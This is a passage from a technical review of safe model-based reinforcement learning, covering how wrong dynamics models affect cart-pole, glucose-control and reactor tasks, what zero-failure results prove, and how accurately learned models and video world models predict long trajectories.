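In cart-pole, the actual pole is three times as heavy as the model assumes and 20 per cent longer, while the cart is 20 per cent lighter. But the total mass is the same, and near the upright position the other differences almost cancel in their effect on the pole. For the same tilt and push, its angular acceleration is only about 2 per cent lower than predicted. The error is larger for the cart, which accelerates about 17 per cent more than predicted for a given push.

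Three parameters determine how insulin works in the one-hormone glucose task. Insulin leaves the blood at rate *n*, its effect builds up at a rate set by *p₃*, and the effect fades at rate *p₂*. The total effect of a dose is roughly proportional to:

p₃ / (p₂·n)

In the actual environment, *p₃* is 67 per cent lower than assumed, *p₂* is 65 per cent lower and *n* is 29 per cent lower. The effect of a dose therefore builds up more slowly but lasts almost three times as long, and its total effect is about 33 per cent greater than the model predicts. That error could cause an overdose, but it is far smaller than one would expect from the individual parameter errors.

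In two of the tasks, the models err on the side of safety. In the two-hormone task, the three effects of sustained insulin are only 19 to 56 per cent as large as the model predicts. A controller that relies on the model will therefore tend to give too little insulin, which makes dangerously low blood sugar less likely.

The reactor model has only two wrong parameters, one by 5 per cent and the other by 10. The 5 per cent error has a large effect because the parameter is inside an exponential. At 130 °C, the feed temperature, the by-product reaction runs at only about a third of the predicted speed. This reaction gives off heat, while the reaction affected by the other error absorbs heat and runs faster than predicted. In any given state, the actual reactor therefore produces less heat than the model predicts, which reduces the risk of overheating.

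Tian and colleagues also tested larger errors. They varied *n* and *p₂* in the one-hormone task to imitate patients who respond differently, and counted the failures in the first 100 episodes. RL-AR failed only when both parameters were at most 3/8 of their assumed values. If *p₃* stays fixed, reducing both to 3/8 makes the total effect of a dose about seven times as large. The glucose controller thus has a wide margin for error, though only relative to a failure limit of 10 mg/dL.

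According to the paper, the MPC controller caused all of these failures because its model was misleading. The agent then learned to correct MPC's actions and stopped failing. With the largest errors, β fell quickly and the learned policy took over. This recovery would come too late for a real patient, because the agent had to fail to discover that its model was wrong.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that RL-AR assumes the estimated model is accurate enough to produce a workable safe controller. They suggest updating the model with data from the actual environment, but note that it is hard to adjust all the parameters from a few observations. Keeping the system safe while the model changes would also need careful design.

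### What do zero failures prove?

RL-AR completed 500 episodes on each task without a failure, 100 in each of five runs. If every episode had the same probability *p* of failure, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.6 per cent, so the result would rule out failure rates above about one in 170 episodes with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones.

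But the episodes within a run are not independent. The agent carries its policy and its weight β from one episode to the next, so a harmful learned habit could cause failures throughout one run and none in another. Each task has only five runs from which to estimate *q*, the share of training runs with at least one failure. The probability that all five are free of failures is (1 − *q*)⁵, so five runs without a failure rule out only values of *q* above about 45 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a failure.

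Even 300 runs would differ only in their random seeds. All five runs of each task used the same actual system and the same estimated model, so the results don't show how often RL-AR would fail with other reactors or other patients.

### Learning the dynamics of cart-pole

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) gave the agent less knowledge of the dynamics. It split the system into a known prior model and an unknown error, which a Gaussian process learned from data. In the cart-pole task, the agent had no earlier observations of the system. It had to move the cart from −2 m to 2.6 m on a rail that ended at 3 m, without letting the pole fall to the floor.

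At each step, the agent makes two plans that share the same first action. For the performance plan, it looks up to 15 steps ahead for the best route to the goal. The safety plan covers only a few steps and has to end in a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe. The agent checks the safety plan using an uncertainty region around each predicted state, much as Goodall's shield does. If the agent can't find a new safety plan at the next step, it continues with the previous one and then switches to the backup controller.

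Koller and colleagues ran their experiment six times, with eight episodes of 50 steps each time. With a two-step safety plan, none of the 48 episodes failed at any of the three performance horizons they tried. Without the safety plan, 87.5 per cent of episodes failed at a performance horizon of 5 steps, 10.4 per cent at 10 steps and 18.7 per cent at 15 steps. At 5 steps, the agent did not look far enough ahead to detect the danger. At 15 steps, it often could not find a plan that met the limits and had no backup plan.

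The safety plan reduced performance only slightly at a horizon of 15 steps, where the agent's final cost was 163 with the plan and 153 without it. At a horizon of 5 steps, however, the safe agent's cost was above 1,000.

This is better evidence for learned dynamics than RL-AR's results, but the Gaussian process did not make the system safe on its own. Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller from a linearised version of the true cart-pole equations, which an agent facing an unfamiliar system would not have. The safety plan also covered only two steps, so predictions had to be reliable only over a short horizon. In a separate test on a pendulum, exploration worked best with four-step safety plans. With five steps, the uncertainty region at the end of the plan became so large that the agent was initially too cautious to explore well.

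Koller and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also depends on the width of the uncertainty regions. In their experiments, they set it to two standard deviations because the width required by the theory can be too conservative. Six repetitions without a failure would still be compatible with failures in up to 39 per cent of training runs.

SafeCARL was tested in more runs. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with the cart-pole equations but gave them the wrong parameters. The cart was 50 per cent too heavy, and the pole had half its true mass and was 20 per cent too short. The agent learned a correction using 100 random features, which are randomly chosen sine and cosine functions of the state. Fitting the correction only requires finding the best weight for each feature, which takes much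 less computation than training a full Gaussian process.

SafeCARL defines safety through a function of the cart's position *p* in metres and its velocity *v* in metres per second:

h = 1 − p²/2.5² − v²/3²

The value of *h* is 1 when the cart stands still at the centre and 0 at the edge of the safe region. A planner first proposes an action. A safety filter then makes the smallest change for which the predicted next state satisfies:

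h(next) ≥ 0.3·h(now) + S

The 0.3 limits how quickly the cart can approach the edge. The agent computes the safety margin *S* from its recent prediction errors using conformal prediction.

In 100 training runs, SafeCARL never left the safe region. With the same filter but no margin *S*, only 19 runs stayed safe. The unsafe runs mostly crossed the edge by a small amount, and the lowest value of *h* averaged −0.013 across all 100. When a controller operates right at the limit, a small prediction error is enough to push it over. On a simulated quadrotor with nine state variables, 98 of 100 runs stayed safe with the margin and none did without it.

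One hundred runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent per run, a much tighter limit than five runs can give. But the safe region covers only the cart's position and velocity, so a falling pole does not count as a failure. The runs therefore show that SafeCARL could keep the cart within bounds, which is easier than also keeping an unstable pole upright. Its safety filter also checks only one step ahead, so errors cannot build up within the check itself.

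Other work on cart-pole often relies on known dynamics. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) derives its safe policy and safe region from a linearised model of the system. Goodall learned the dynamics with Gaussian processes and compared the resulting shield with two earlier shielding methods that had no violations but required known, deterministic dynamics. Goodall's shield allowed some violations early in training but also prevented all of them by the end, even though the policy it protected was unsafe on its own.

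*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a cart-pole model trained from scratch. Its agent, Dyna-SAuR, starts with recorded data and a definition of failure, but no equations for the system and no safe controller. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and treats the model as uncertain where they disagree.

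The agent then trains a safety filter entirely inside the model. In these rollouts, entering a region where the model is too uncertain counts as a failure, as does breaking a safety limit. The agent uses the filter to collect new data from the real system only after the filter passes a test in the model. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty in more regions, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

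On a version of cart-pole with a goal near the system's physical limits, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. The methods Eisele and colleagues compared it with failed at least a hundred times as often. The recorded data came from states far from the goal, so the agent had to extend its model to unfamiliar states to succeed. This is good evidence that an agent can learn cart-pole's dynamics without equations and with very few failures.

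Other controllers had to collect the initial data, and the failure count began only after that, so the results do not show that an agent can learn these tasks from scratch without failures. The method guarantees safety in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever the networks agree, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

### Learning the dynamics of a reactor

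There is much less evidence on learned reactor dynamics, although the safety requirements are stricter. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* explains that process plants typically have to stay within their limits at every step, during and after training.

*Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) applies learning-based MPC to a simulated stirred tank reactor whose dynamics may be hard to model accurately. The method combines learning with a controller built around a model, and the paper does not test reactor dynamics learned from scratch.

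The nearest example of a process plant with partly learned dynamics is a simulation of three connected water tanks. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) gave the controller a linear model of the tanks around their normal operating point. A Gaussian process learned the remaining nonlinear behaviour, starting from 200 measurements taken near that point. The controller had to keep each water level between 45 and 87 per cent while it explored.

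The safety method had no violations in five rounds of exploration, lasting about 2,000 seconds. But the task was not very dangerous. Without the method, one tank's level dipped only to 44.8 per cent when its target was 45.2, just above the limit. Water tanks also tend to stabilize themselves, because a fuller tank drains faster, so prediction errors fade. In a reactor that produces heat, however, a rise in temperature can speed up the reactions and raise the temperature further.

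Tonini and colleagues also tested a simpler system with two state variables, and the controller again had no violations. But in the first three rounds, the Gaussian process's 95 per cent error ranges contained the true value at only 37 per cent of the test points. The safety guarantee assumes that these ranges are reliable, so the lack of violations in those rounds is not evidence that the guarantee held. The controller may have stayed in states where its errors did no harm.

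## How accurately do models trained from scratch predict long trajectories?

The cart-pole controllers that learned their dynamics relied on very short predictions. Koller and colleagues' safety plans covered two steps, and SafeCARL's filter predicted only one. Other dangers take longer to appear. If a bad footstep makes a walking robot fall a second later, a controller that runs 50 times per second has to predict 50 steps to anticipate the fall. A model without known equations can predict that far only if what it learned from data stays accurate over the whole rollout.

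### Measuring long-run accuracy

The usual test is open-loop prediction. Developers take a recorded trajectory that was not in the training data and give the model the starting state, often with a short history, and the recorded actions. The model then predicts the rest without any new measurements, and the developers plot its error at each step. Because metres and radians can't be averaged directly, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, divide each variable's error by its usual spread:

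error at step k = √( (1/d) Σⱼ ((ŝₖⱼ − sₖⱼ)/σⱼ)² )

Here *d* is the number of state variables and σⱼ is the standard deviation of variable *j* in the training data. The reported figure is the average over 1,000 trajectories.

On this scale, a forecast that ignores the starting state and always predicts the long-run average has an error of about 1, so a model whose error has reached 1 is no more accurate than that average. A realistic trajectory unrelated to the true one has an error of about 1.4, because both vary around the average.

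Over short horizons, a better naive forecast is that nothing changes, since a robot moves very little in a fiftieth of a second. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) compares its model with this forecast for a humanoid crossing stepping stones. Throughout a horizon of 1.5 seconds, the model predicted depth measurements better than repeating the first observation did. Its predictions were also more accurate when it was given the actions the robot actually took than when it was given other actions. This second comparison matters for safe exploration because a model that ignores actions can't be used to identify dangerous ones.

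A third measure is the time until the prediction becomes useless. Developers set a tolerance and record the first step at which the error exceeds it. This shows directly how long a plan can be, but only for that tolerance, and an error that is harmless in the middle of a room may be dangerous at the top of a staircase. Steps also need converting into time, because a hundred steps last two seconds on Dai and colleagues' walking robot but almost 17 hours in the glucose task.

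When the actions in any of these tests come from the policy that collected the data, the rollout tends to stay in familiar states. A low error is then weak evidence that the model can predict the results of actions an exploring agent might try.

### How short rollouts became the norm

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which made short rollouts standard practice. MBPO starts each practice rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and stops it after *k* steps. Errors can grow for only *k* steps, and the many starting points together cover the whole task. Goodall's agent practises in much the same way.

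The theory behind MBPO shows what determines the best length. Let ε_m be the share of probability that the model misplaces per step under the current policy. Let ε_π be the difference between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. With *h* as the effective horizon and r_max as the largest reward per step, their bound on how much the rollouts can overstate the real total reward simplifies to:

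2·r_max·h·(h·γᵏ·ε_π + k·ε_m)

As *k* grows, the first term in brackets shrinks because longer rollouts depend less on the states the old policy visited, and the second grows because model errors add up. One more step lowers the first term by γᵏ·ε_π and raises the second by ε_m, so a longer rollout reduces their sum only while ε_m is less than γᵏ·ε_π. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half as large as the policy change, and zero if the two are equal.

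In practice, developers can measure the model's error only on data from the old policy. Janner and colleagues first assumed the worst case for the new policy, adding twice the policy change (2ε_π) to the measured error (ε_m). That sum is always more than γᵏ·ε_π, so under the resulting bound it was best not to use the model at all. They then measured how the error rose as the policy changed. It rose more slowly in models trained on more data, which justified rollouts of more than zero steps.

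In experiments with MBPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the model's rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts still kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the agent learned less well from them. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that Soft Actor-Critic reached in 3 million.

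These short rollouts speed up learning, but a 15-step rollout can't show an accident at step 100. The agent has to use a learned value function to estimate everything beyond the end of the rollout, and there is little data for estimating safety costs until accidents have happened.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on a simple linear system in which a single number, ρ, determined whether disturbances died out or grew. When ρ was below 1, disturbances died out, and the prediction error rose briefly and then levelled off. Accuracy deteriorated quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 did not make errors compound faster, provided the variables did not affect one another more strongly overall. This fits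 the Lipschitz bound, which does not contain the number of variables.

Much of the error in this test was unavoidable because the researchers randomized the effect of the actions in every trajectory. When they removed that effect, the error fell about a hundredfold, but the curves kept a similar shape.

On simulated robots, the error also often levelled off, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control. Two very simple models, a linear one and one that predicted zero for every variable, were hard for the neural networks to beat on long-run error. A constant prediction of zero can't guide a controller, so a fairly low long-run error doesn't by itself make a model useful.

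Lambert and colleagues also found that models were more accurate where they had more data. On cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, one-step errors shrank as the controller steadied the system near its target, where it spent most of its time. So a model trained on a cautious agent's data is likely to be most accurate in states where the agent is already safe.

Step length also affects accuracy. On recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor, models trained on less frequent measurements predicted more accurately, although each of their steps covered more time. Such models need fewer steps to predict a second ahead, but they can't predict what happens between steps.

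### Why a flat error curve can mislead

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of model on simple physics tasks with no randomness. All four could observe the full state and learned from the same randomly collected episodes. The first was the recurrent model from DreamerV3 (a predecessor of Dreamer 4), which carries a compressed memory from step to step. The second was a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The third, Diffusion Forcing, produces predictions by gradually removing noise. The fourth, MoSim, learns how fast each variable changes, as an equation of motion does.

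Each model received 10 true steps and predicted the next 90. The table gives the mean squared error on four of the tasks, whose units differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable:

| Model | Spinning top | Rolling cylinder | Ball circling on a string | Steady rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3's recurrent model | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 |
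| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 |

On the spinning top, the worst model's error was 540 times the best one's. Lambert and colleagues had found that the choice of model mattered much less than the system being modeled, but they mostly compared variants of the same kind of one-step network.

MoSim had an advantage because its developers told it which variables are positions and which are velocities. This design suits smooth motion but not abrupt changes. On the Atari game Pong, MoSim had the highest error of the four models, about eight times that of Diffusion Forcing.

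MoSim's error also grew exponentially on longer rollouts, despite its excellent early predictions. It predicts each state only from the one before, so nothing corrects earlier errors. The other models' error rose less steeply. Li, Xia and colleagues suggest that these models may gradually lose information about the particular trajectory and rely instead on what they have learned about the dynamics in general.

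A flat curve can thus be a sign of failure. Suppose a model of a pendulum predicts realistic swings, but their timing is unrelated to the real pendulum's. Its normalized error will stay near 1.4 however long the rollout. If it predicts the average angle instead, its error will stay near 1. Physical limits can also flatten the curve, since the error in a joint angle can't exceed the joint's range.

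A flat or falling error curve is sometimes a good sign, because the real system's later states also depend little on its starting state. The error on the spinning top fell late in the rollout, probably because the top had come to rest and was easy to predict. In Song and Cai's graph models, disturbances also died out quickly. The slope alone doesn't show whether a flat or falling curve is a good sign, so developers have to compare the curve's height with the error of a naive forecast.

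Safety checks are seriously compromised when a model's predictions stop depending on the starting state. The model may correctly estimate that one walk in ten ends in a fall but still be unable to predict whether the robot will fall from its current position.

### Rollouts of several hundred steps

The strongest challenge to short rollouts comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without further contact with the real system. Most offline methods combine short rollouts with pessimism. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUBAY, a method that drops the penalty for uncertainty and uses long rollouts.

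The reason has to do with what happens at the end of a rollout. After *H* steps, the agent estimates the value of an action as:

r̂₁ + γ·r̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹·r̂_H + γᴴ·Q

The r̂ terms are predicted rewards, and *Q* is a learned estimate of all later reward. Without pessimism, *Q* tends to be much too high for actions that are missing from the data. At γ = 0.99, *Q*'s weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps, 37 per cent after 100 and less than 1 per cent after 500. A long rollout therefore makes the agent rely less on *Q* and more on the model, which helps as long as the model's errors are smaller than *Q*'s.

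NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the same data and uses one of them for each rollout. It ends the rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It also applies layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network so that their overall size is fixed. With *m* signals, that size is √m. Since the network predicts the change in the state, one step can move the average predicted state by at most √m·‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the most by which the final layer can amplify the signals. Over *H* steps, this gives:

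‖ŝ_H − s₀‖ ≤ H·√m·‖W‖

Ni and colleagues call this a linear bound on compounding. It limits the distance between the prediction and the starting state, not between the prediction and the truth, so a model that always predicts no movement satisfies it. The bound does rule out exponential growth in this distance, which is a problem in practice. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps without layer normalization. With it, they stayed bounded and the prediction error grew much less.

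NEUBAY's rollouts were far longer than MBPO's. Ni and colleagues report rollout lengths for 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In 21 of these tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the maximum was between 256 and 1,000.

The researchers also changed one setting at a time. The table gives average scores on two sets of simulated walking and running tasks, where a score of 100 corresponds to expert performance:

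| Version | D4RL (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 20 networks instead of 100 | 71.6 | 60.3 |
| 5 networks | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Rollouts end at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Rollouts end at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| Mild penalty for uncertainty (0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Strong penalty (5.0) | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Ending rollouts earlier lowered scores the most, because the agent then relied on inflated values of *Q*. However, these scores measure the final policy's performance, which can be good even if the model's prediction for step 300 is wrong. They are weaker evidence that such a prediction is accurate enough for a shield to use.

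NEUBAY also did poorly on narrow data, the kind a cautious explorer tends to collect. On medium-quality datasets, it was among the best methods in 5 of 7 cases with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On one narrow Hopper dataset, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised its score from 54 to 106. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

They also tuned two settings for each dataset based on how well the finished policies performed in the true environment. This is common in offline research, but an agent that has to be safe from its first episode can't test several policies to find the right settings.

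### Training a model to cope with its own errors

In ordinary training, a model predicts one step ahead from true states. During a rollout, its inputs are its own slightly wrong predictions, which it has never had to deal with before. Multi-step training removes this distribution shift by feeding the predictions back during training as well. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, minimize:

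(1/N) Σₖ αᵏ·(error k steps ahead)

The sum runs from 1 to *N*, and α sets how much the later steps count. With N = 1, this is ordinary one-step training. They used N = 8 and gave the model 32 steps of history.

They mainly tested on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot whose state they describe with 45 numbers. Eight steps on this robot last only 0.16 seconds, but the predictions stayed close to the recorded trajectories for much longer. Across robot arms, quadrupeds and humanoids, the same network had significantly larger errors when trained one step at a time. DreamerV3's type of recurrent model did about as well as theirs when it was also trained over multiple steps, so most of the gain seems to come from the training rather than the network's design.

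Longer training rollouts need more memory and computing time, so developers have to limit their length. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) adapts the length to the model's uncertainty and compares the resulting model with one trained on rollouts fixed at eight steps. In an example with the ANYmal D robot, both models predicted each joint angle to within about 2 degrees for 32 steps. By step 96, the robot had collapsed in the fixed-length model's prediction, while the adaptive model's error was only about 5 degrees after 160 steps.

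*SkyJEPA* (2026) argues that better training losses alone can't remove compounding error as long as a model reuses its predicted states as inputs. It proposes predicting a compact abstract representation of the system instead, and reports more accurate long-horizon predictions for quadrotors. *BeJEPA* (2026) also predicts in an abstract representation, but its forecasts for a real humanoid robot drifted after a fraction of a second.

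Adding noise to the inputs during training has a similar purpose to multi-step training. The noise imitates the model's earlier mistakes, so the model learns to predict the right next state from a slightly wrong one. Diffusion Forcing is a closely related technique that learns by restoring sequences corrupted with noise. In *SmallWorlds*, its error on the spinning top was 2.3, compared with 64 for the transformer. The two models also differ in other ways, so the noise may not account for the whole difference. Li, Xia and colleagues suspect that the noise also reduces precision somewhat, which would explain why MoSim was more accurate on several smooth motions.

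Developers can also build physics into the model. A Lagrangian network learns the robot's energy as a function of its position and speed, then uses the laws of mechanics to compute accelerations from it. *Structured Latent Dynamics for Long-Horizon Embodied World Models* (2026) uses a related design, in which the predicted system can gain or lose energy only through its motors and explicitly modelled losses such as friction. The learned energy function may still be wrong, but the model can't predict that a robot will speed up without a source of energy, as an ordinary network can.

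*STRIDE* (2026) measured how prediction error grew over 30 steps on a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid. A plain network's error grew almost exponentially, while a Lagrangian network's grew roughly linearly. STRIDE reduced the error further by adding a learned random component for contact with the ground. Both the Lagrangian network and STRIDE start from the laws of mechanics, so they are not trained entirely from scratch. This approach suits rigid machines better than a patient's metabolism, for which no equally exact laws are known.

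*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews several remedies for compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

### How far ahead can models predict a walking robot?

Legged robots are hard to predict because they have many joints and their dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. Reported prediction horizons range from less than a fifth of a second to several seconds, partly because the studies measure different things.

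*BeJEPA* reports one of the shorter accurate prediction horizons. On a real humanoid robot, predictions of position and heading stayed close to the measurements for about 8 steps, or 160 milliseconds, but eventually drifted substantially. The error in the model's internal representation grew only linearly over 64 steps, so it was a poor indicator of how inaccurate the physical predictions had become.

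The model in *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) appears much more accurate. Given five steps of history, it predicted the movements of two different quadrupeds for 85 steps, with only minor deviations near the end. But the paper reports numerical errors only for the shorter window used in training.

The 160-step example with ANYmal D left out the robot's position and heading because they weren't in the model's observations. These are among the hardest quantities to predict, since errors in speed and turning accumulate in them. Joint angles are easier to predict because a regular gait keeps returning them to similar values. A model that predicts the gait correctly for three seconds may still be wrong about whether the robot's next step will take it over a ledge.

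More data from the same robot does not necessarily let a model predict accurately further ahead. In *SuperMimic* (2026), the 8-step error of a model of a humanoid robot stayed between 0.007 and 0.011 as the dataset grew from 1 to 264 hours. The model learned many more movements without losing accuracy, but the error was measured over only 0.16 seconds.

Dai and colleagues tested which rollout length was most useful for learning. They trained a model of a two-legged robot in a simulator and adapted it to new conditions, either a 15-kilogram load or a slippery floor. The robot then practised in the adapted model, using rollouts of different lengths. The table gives the share of 500 simulated 20-second walks that it completed afterwards:

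| Length of practice rollouts | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (0.2 s) | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| 1,000 steps (20 s) | 71.4% | 12.6% |

Trajectories of 100 steps are much longer than MBPO's 15, but at 1,000 steps the accumulated errors ruined the policy on the slippery floor. Unlike NEUBAY, this method benefited from a penalty for uncertainty. Success on the slippery floor fell to 77.6 per cent without the penalty and to 60.4 per cent with one ten times as strong.

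The variety of the data mattered even more. When Dai and colleagues trained the model on data from a single policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but in the simulator that policy fell immediately. They then varied the number of policies that collected the data while keeping the total at 40,000 steps. The robot's normalized reward after practice was 0.15 with one policy, 0.42 with 50, and 0.90 with 320. An agent that explores cautiously with one trusted policy would be at the bottom of this range.

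On the real robot, 30 minutes of data from 20 policies were enough to adapt the model. The robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface, while the original policy had failed every time. Dai and colleagues chose policies that could still control the robot and left safer data collection to future work.

Neither this model nor Li, Krause and Hutter's learned only from the real robot. They trained theirs on 6 million simulated steps, equivalent to about 33 hours of walking, before using it to train a policy that worked on real robots. They report that starting without this pretraining remains difficult, because policies exploit the model's errors while exploring. The simulator's equations were known, and falls in it did no damage. The long horizons achieved on legged robots therefore depend largely on data that an agent learning safely on a real machine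 would not have.

### What weather forecasting shows

Weather models are the best evidence that learned models can predict complex systems far ahead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites GraphCast and GenCast, two Google DeepMind models that treat the Earth's weather as a single state made up of millions of numbers and learn how it changes. GraphCast predicts six hours at a time and feeds each prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast is a 40-step rollout in which small errors grow.

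A newer Google DeepMind model predicts the possible paths, sizes and strengths of hurricanes up to 15 days ahead. The US National Hurricane Center has used it since 2025, and in that year's Atlantic season it was among the most accurate models at predicting where storms would go. Long learned rollouts can therefore be useful even when the state is huge and errors grow.

But weather models learn from decades of worldwide records that include many storms, so nobody had to cause a disaster to collect the data. The records also rely heavily on known physics, because meteorologists use physical models to fill the gaps between measurements. An agent starting on a new reactor has no such archive, and it is supposed to avoid the events that its model most needs data on.

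A weather model also has no actions to choose, and the storm takes the same path whatever the forecast. This rules out model exploitation, which can occur when an agent picks its actions by their predicted results.

Finally, forecasters start again from new observations every few hours, so yesterday's errors don't keep growing in today's forecast. An agent using MPC similarly replans after every measurement. But if it acts on a bad prediction, the robot may already be falling, or the insulin already in the patient's blood, when the next measurement arrives.

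## How well do models predict long sequences of camera images or text?

Sensors measure a robot's joint angles directly, but the robot often has to use camera images to tell whether it is holding a fruit or has spilled water on the table. Software agents get most of their information as text. Models of images and text have to predict far more than the few dozen numbers that describe a walking robot, and most build on networks pretrained on large amounts of other data.

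### How a video model predicts

An action-conditioned video model takes a few recent camera images and the robot's next actions, and predicts the next images. Even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, so many models compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers, predict the next list, and turn it back into an image. Most models make their predictions by diffusion, which starts with random noise in place of the future images and removes the noise in steps, guided by the recent images and the actions. The model then uses its predicted images as input to predict the next few, so errors can compound as in any other rollout.

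A realistic prediction can still show the wrong physical outcome. A fruit ten pixels wide fills about half a per cent of a 128-by-128 image, so putting it in the wrong place barely affects the average pixel error. The robot's actions largely determine where its arm will be, but not what happens to the objects it touches. Whether a grasp succeeds may depend on friction or on a gap of a few millimetres that the camera can't show. When two outcomes are possible, a diffusion model usually draws one of them sharply, so the image doesn't show that the other was possible.

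### Replaying real robot actions

The most direct test is to give a model the actions of a real robot and compare its prediction with what happened. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for four tasks: picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. Each model received the first camera image and the recorded actions, and predicted the whole episode without seeing any later image. Episodes with a human operator lasted about two minutes, and about 40 per cent of the attempts in them failed, for example because the gripper closed on nothing.

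GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, checked whether each attempt ended in the right physical state, such as a towel hanging on the rack. Two other measures compared the positions and appearance of the arm and the objects with the real video. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the three.

All seven models started from pretrained networks. The researchers trained five of them further on robot recordings and tested three on human hands without further training, with Cosmos 3 in both groups. The table gives the scores on the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, for episodes with a human operator:

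| Model | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole episode | Physical outcome, first 30 seconds | Physical outcome, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |

The whole-episode scores understate the decline because they include the first 30 seconds. If attempts are spread evenly over the episode, the average score after the first 30 seconds is about 17 for Cosmos 3 and 60 for GE-Sim 2.0. Early accuracy also predicted later accuracy poorly. Cosmos 3 came second for the first minute, but by 70 seconds it had fallen behind IRASim, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

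Every model predicted the arm much better than the objects. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position but 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 over whole episodes for the arm's position across three cameras, compared with 60 for physical outcomes. In one example, the predicted arm followed the real one closely, but the predicted video showed an open drawer that the real robot had closed.

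In the fruit task, the checklist for physical outcomes covers every fruit whose position is clear, including those the robot never touched. If there are three fruits on the table and only one moved, a model that is wrong about that one can still get two of the three items right. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that a model predicted 60 per cent of the attempts correctly, and accuracy on the events that matter for safety may be lower than the scores suggest.

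The recordings with a human operator are also easier to predict than those an exploring agent would produce. Duan and colleagues recorded another 60 episodes in which a learned policy controlled the robot, and its movements included hesitation, jitter and corrections. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.0 for physical outcomes on these episodes, even though they averaged only 23 seconds, compared with 72.5 in the first 30 seconds with a human operator. The comparison is rough because the policy was not tested on drawers, and with so few episodes the margin of error is about 7 points.

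However, an agent that replans with MPC rarely needs to predict a robot's movements two minutes ahead. Over the first ten seconds, GE-Sim 2.0's overall score was 86.1, far better than its score for whole episodes, though its predictions still fell well short of reproducing what happened.

### The bias towards success

In one of the fruit-picking episodes, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model predicts a successful grasp. This is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety check, because the prediction does not show a failure that the planned actions would cause.

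The bias can arise even if the model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose that a certain camera image is four times as common before a miss as before a successful grasp. If 5 per cent of the grasps in the training data are misses, the probability of a miss given this image is:

(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent

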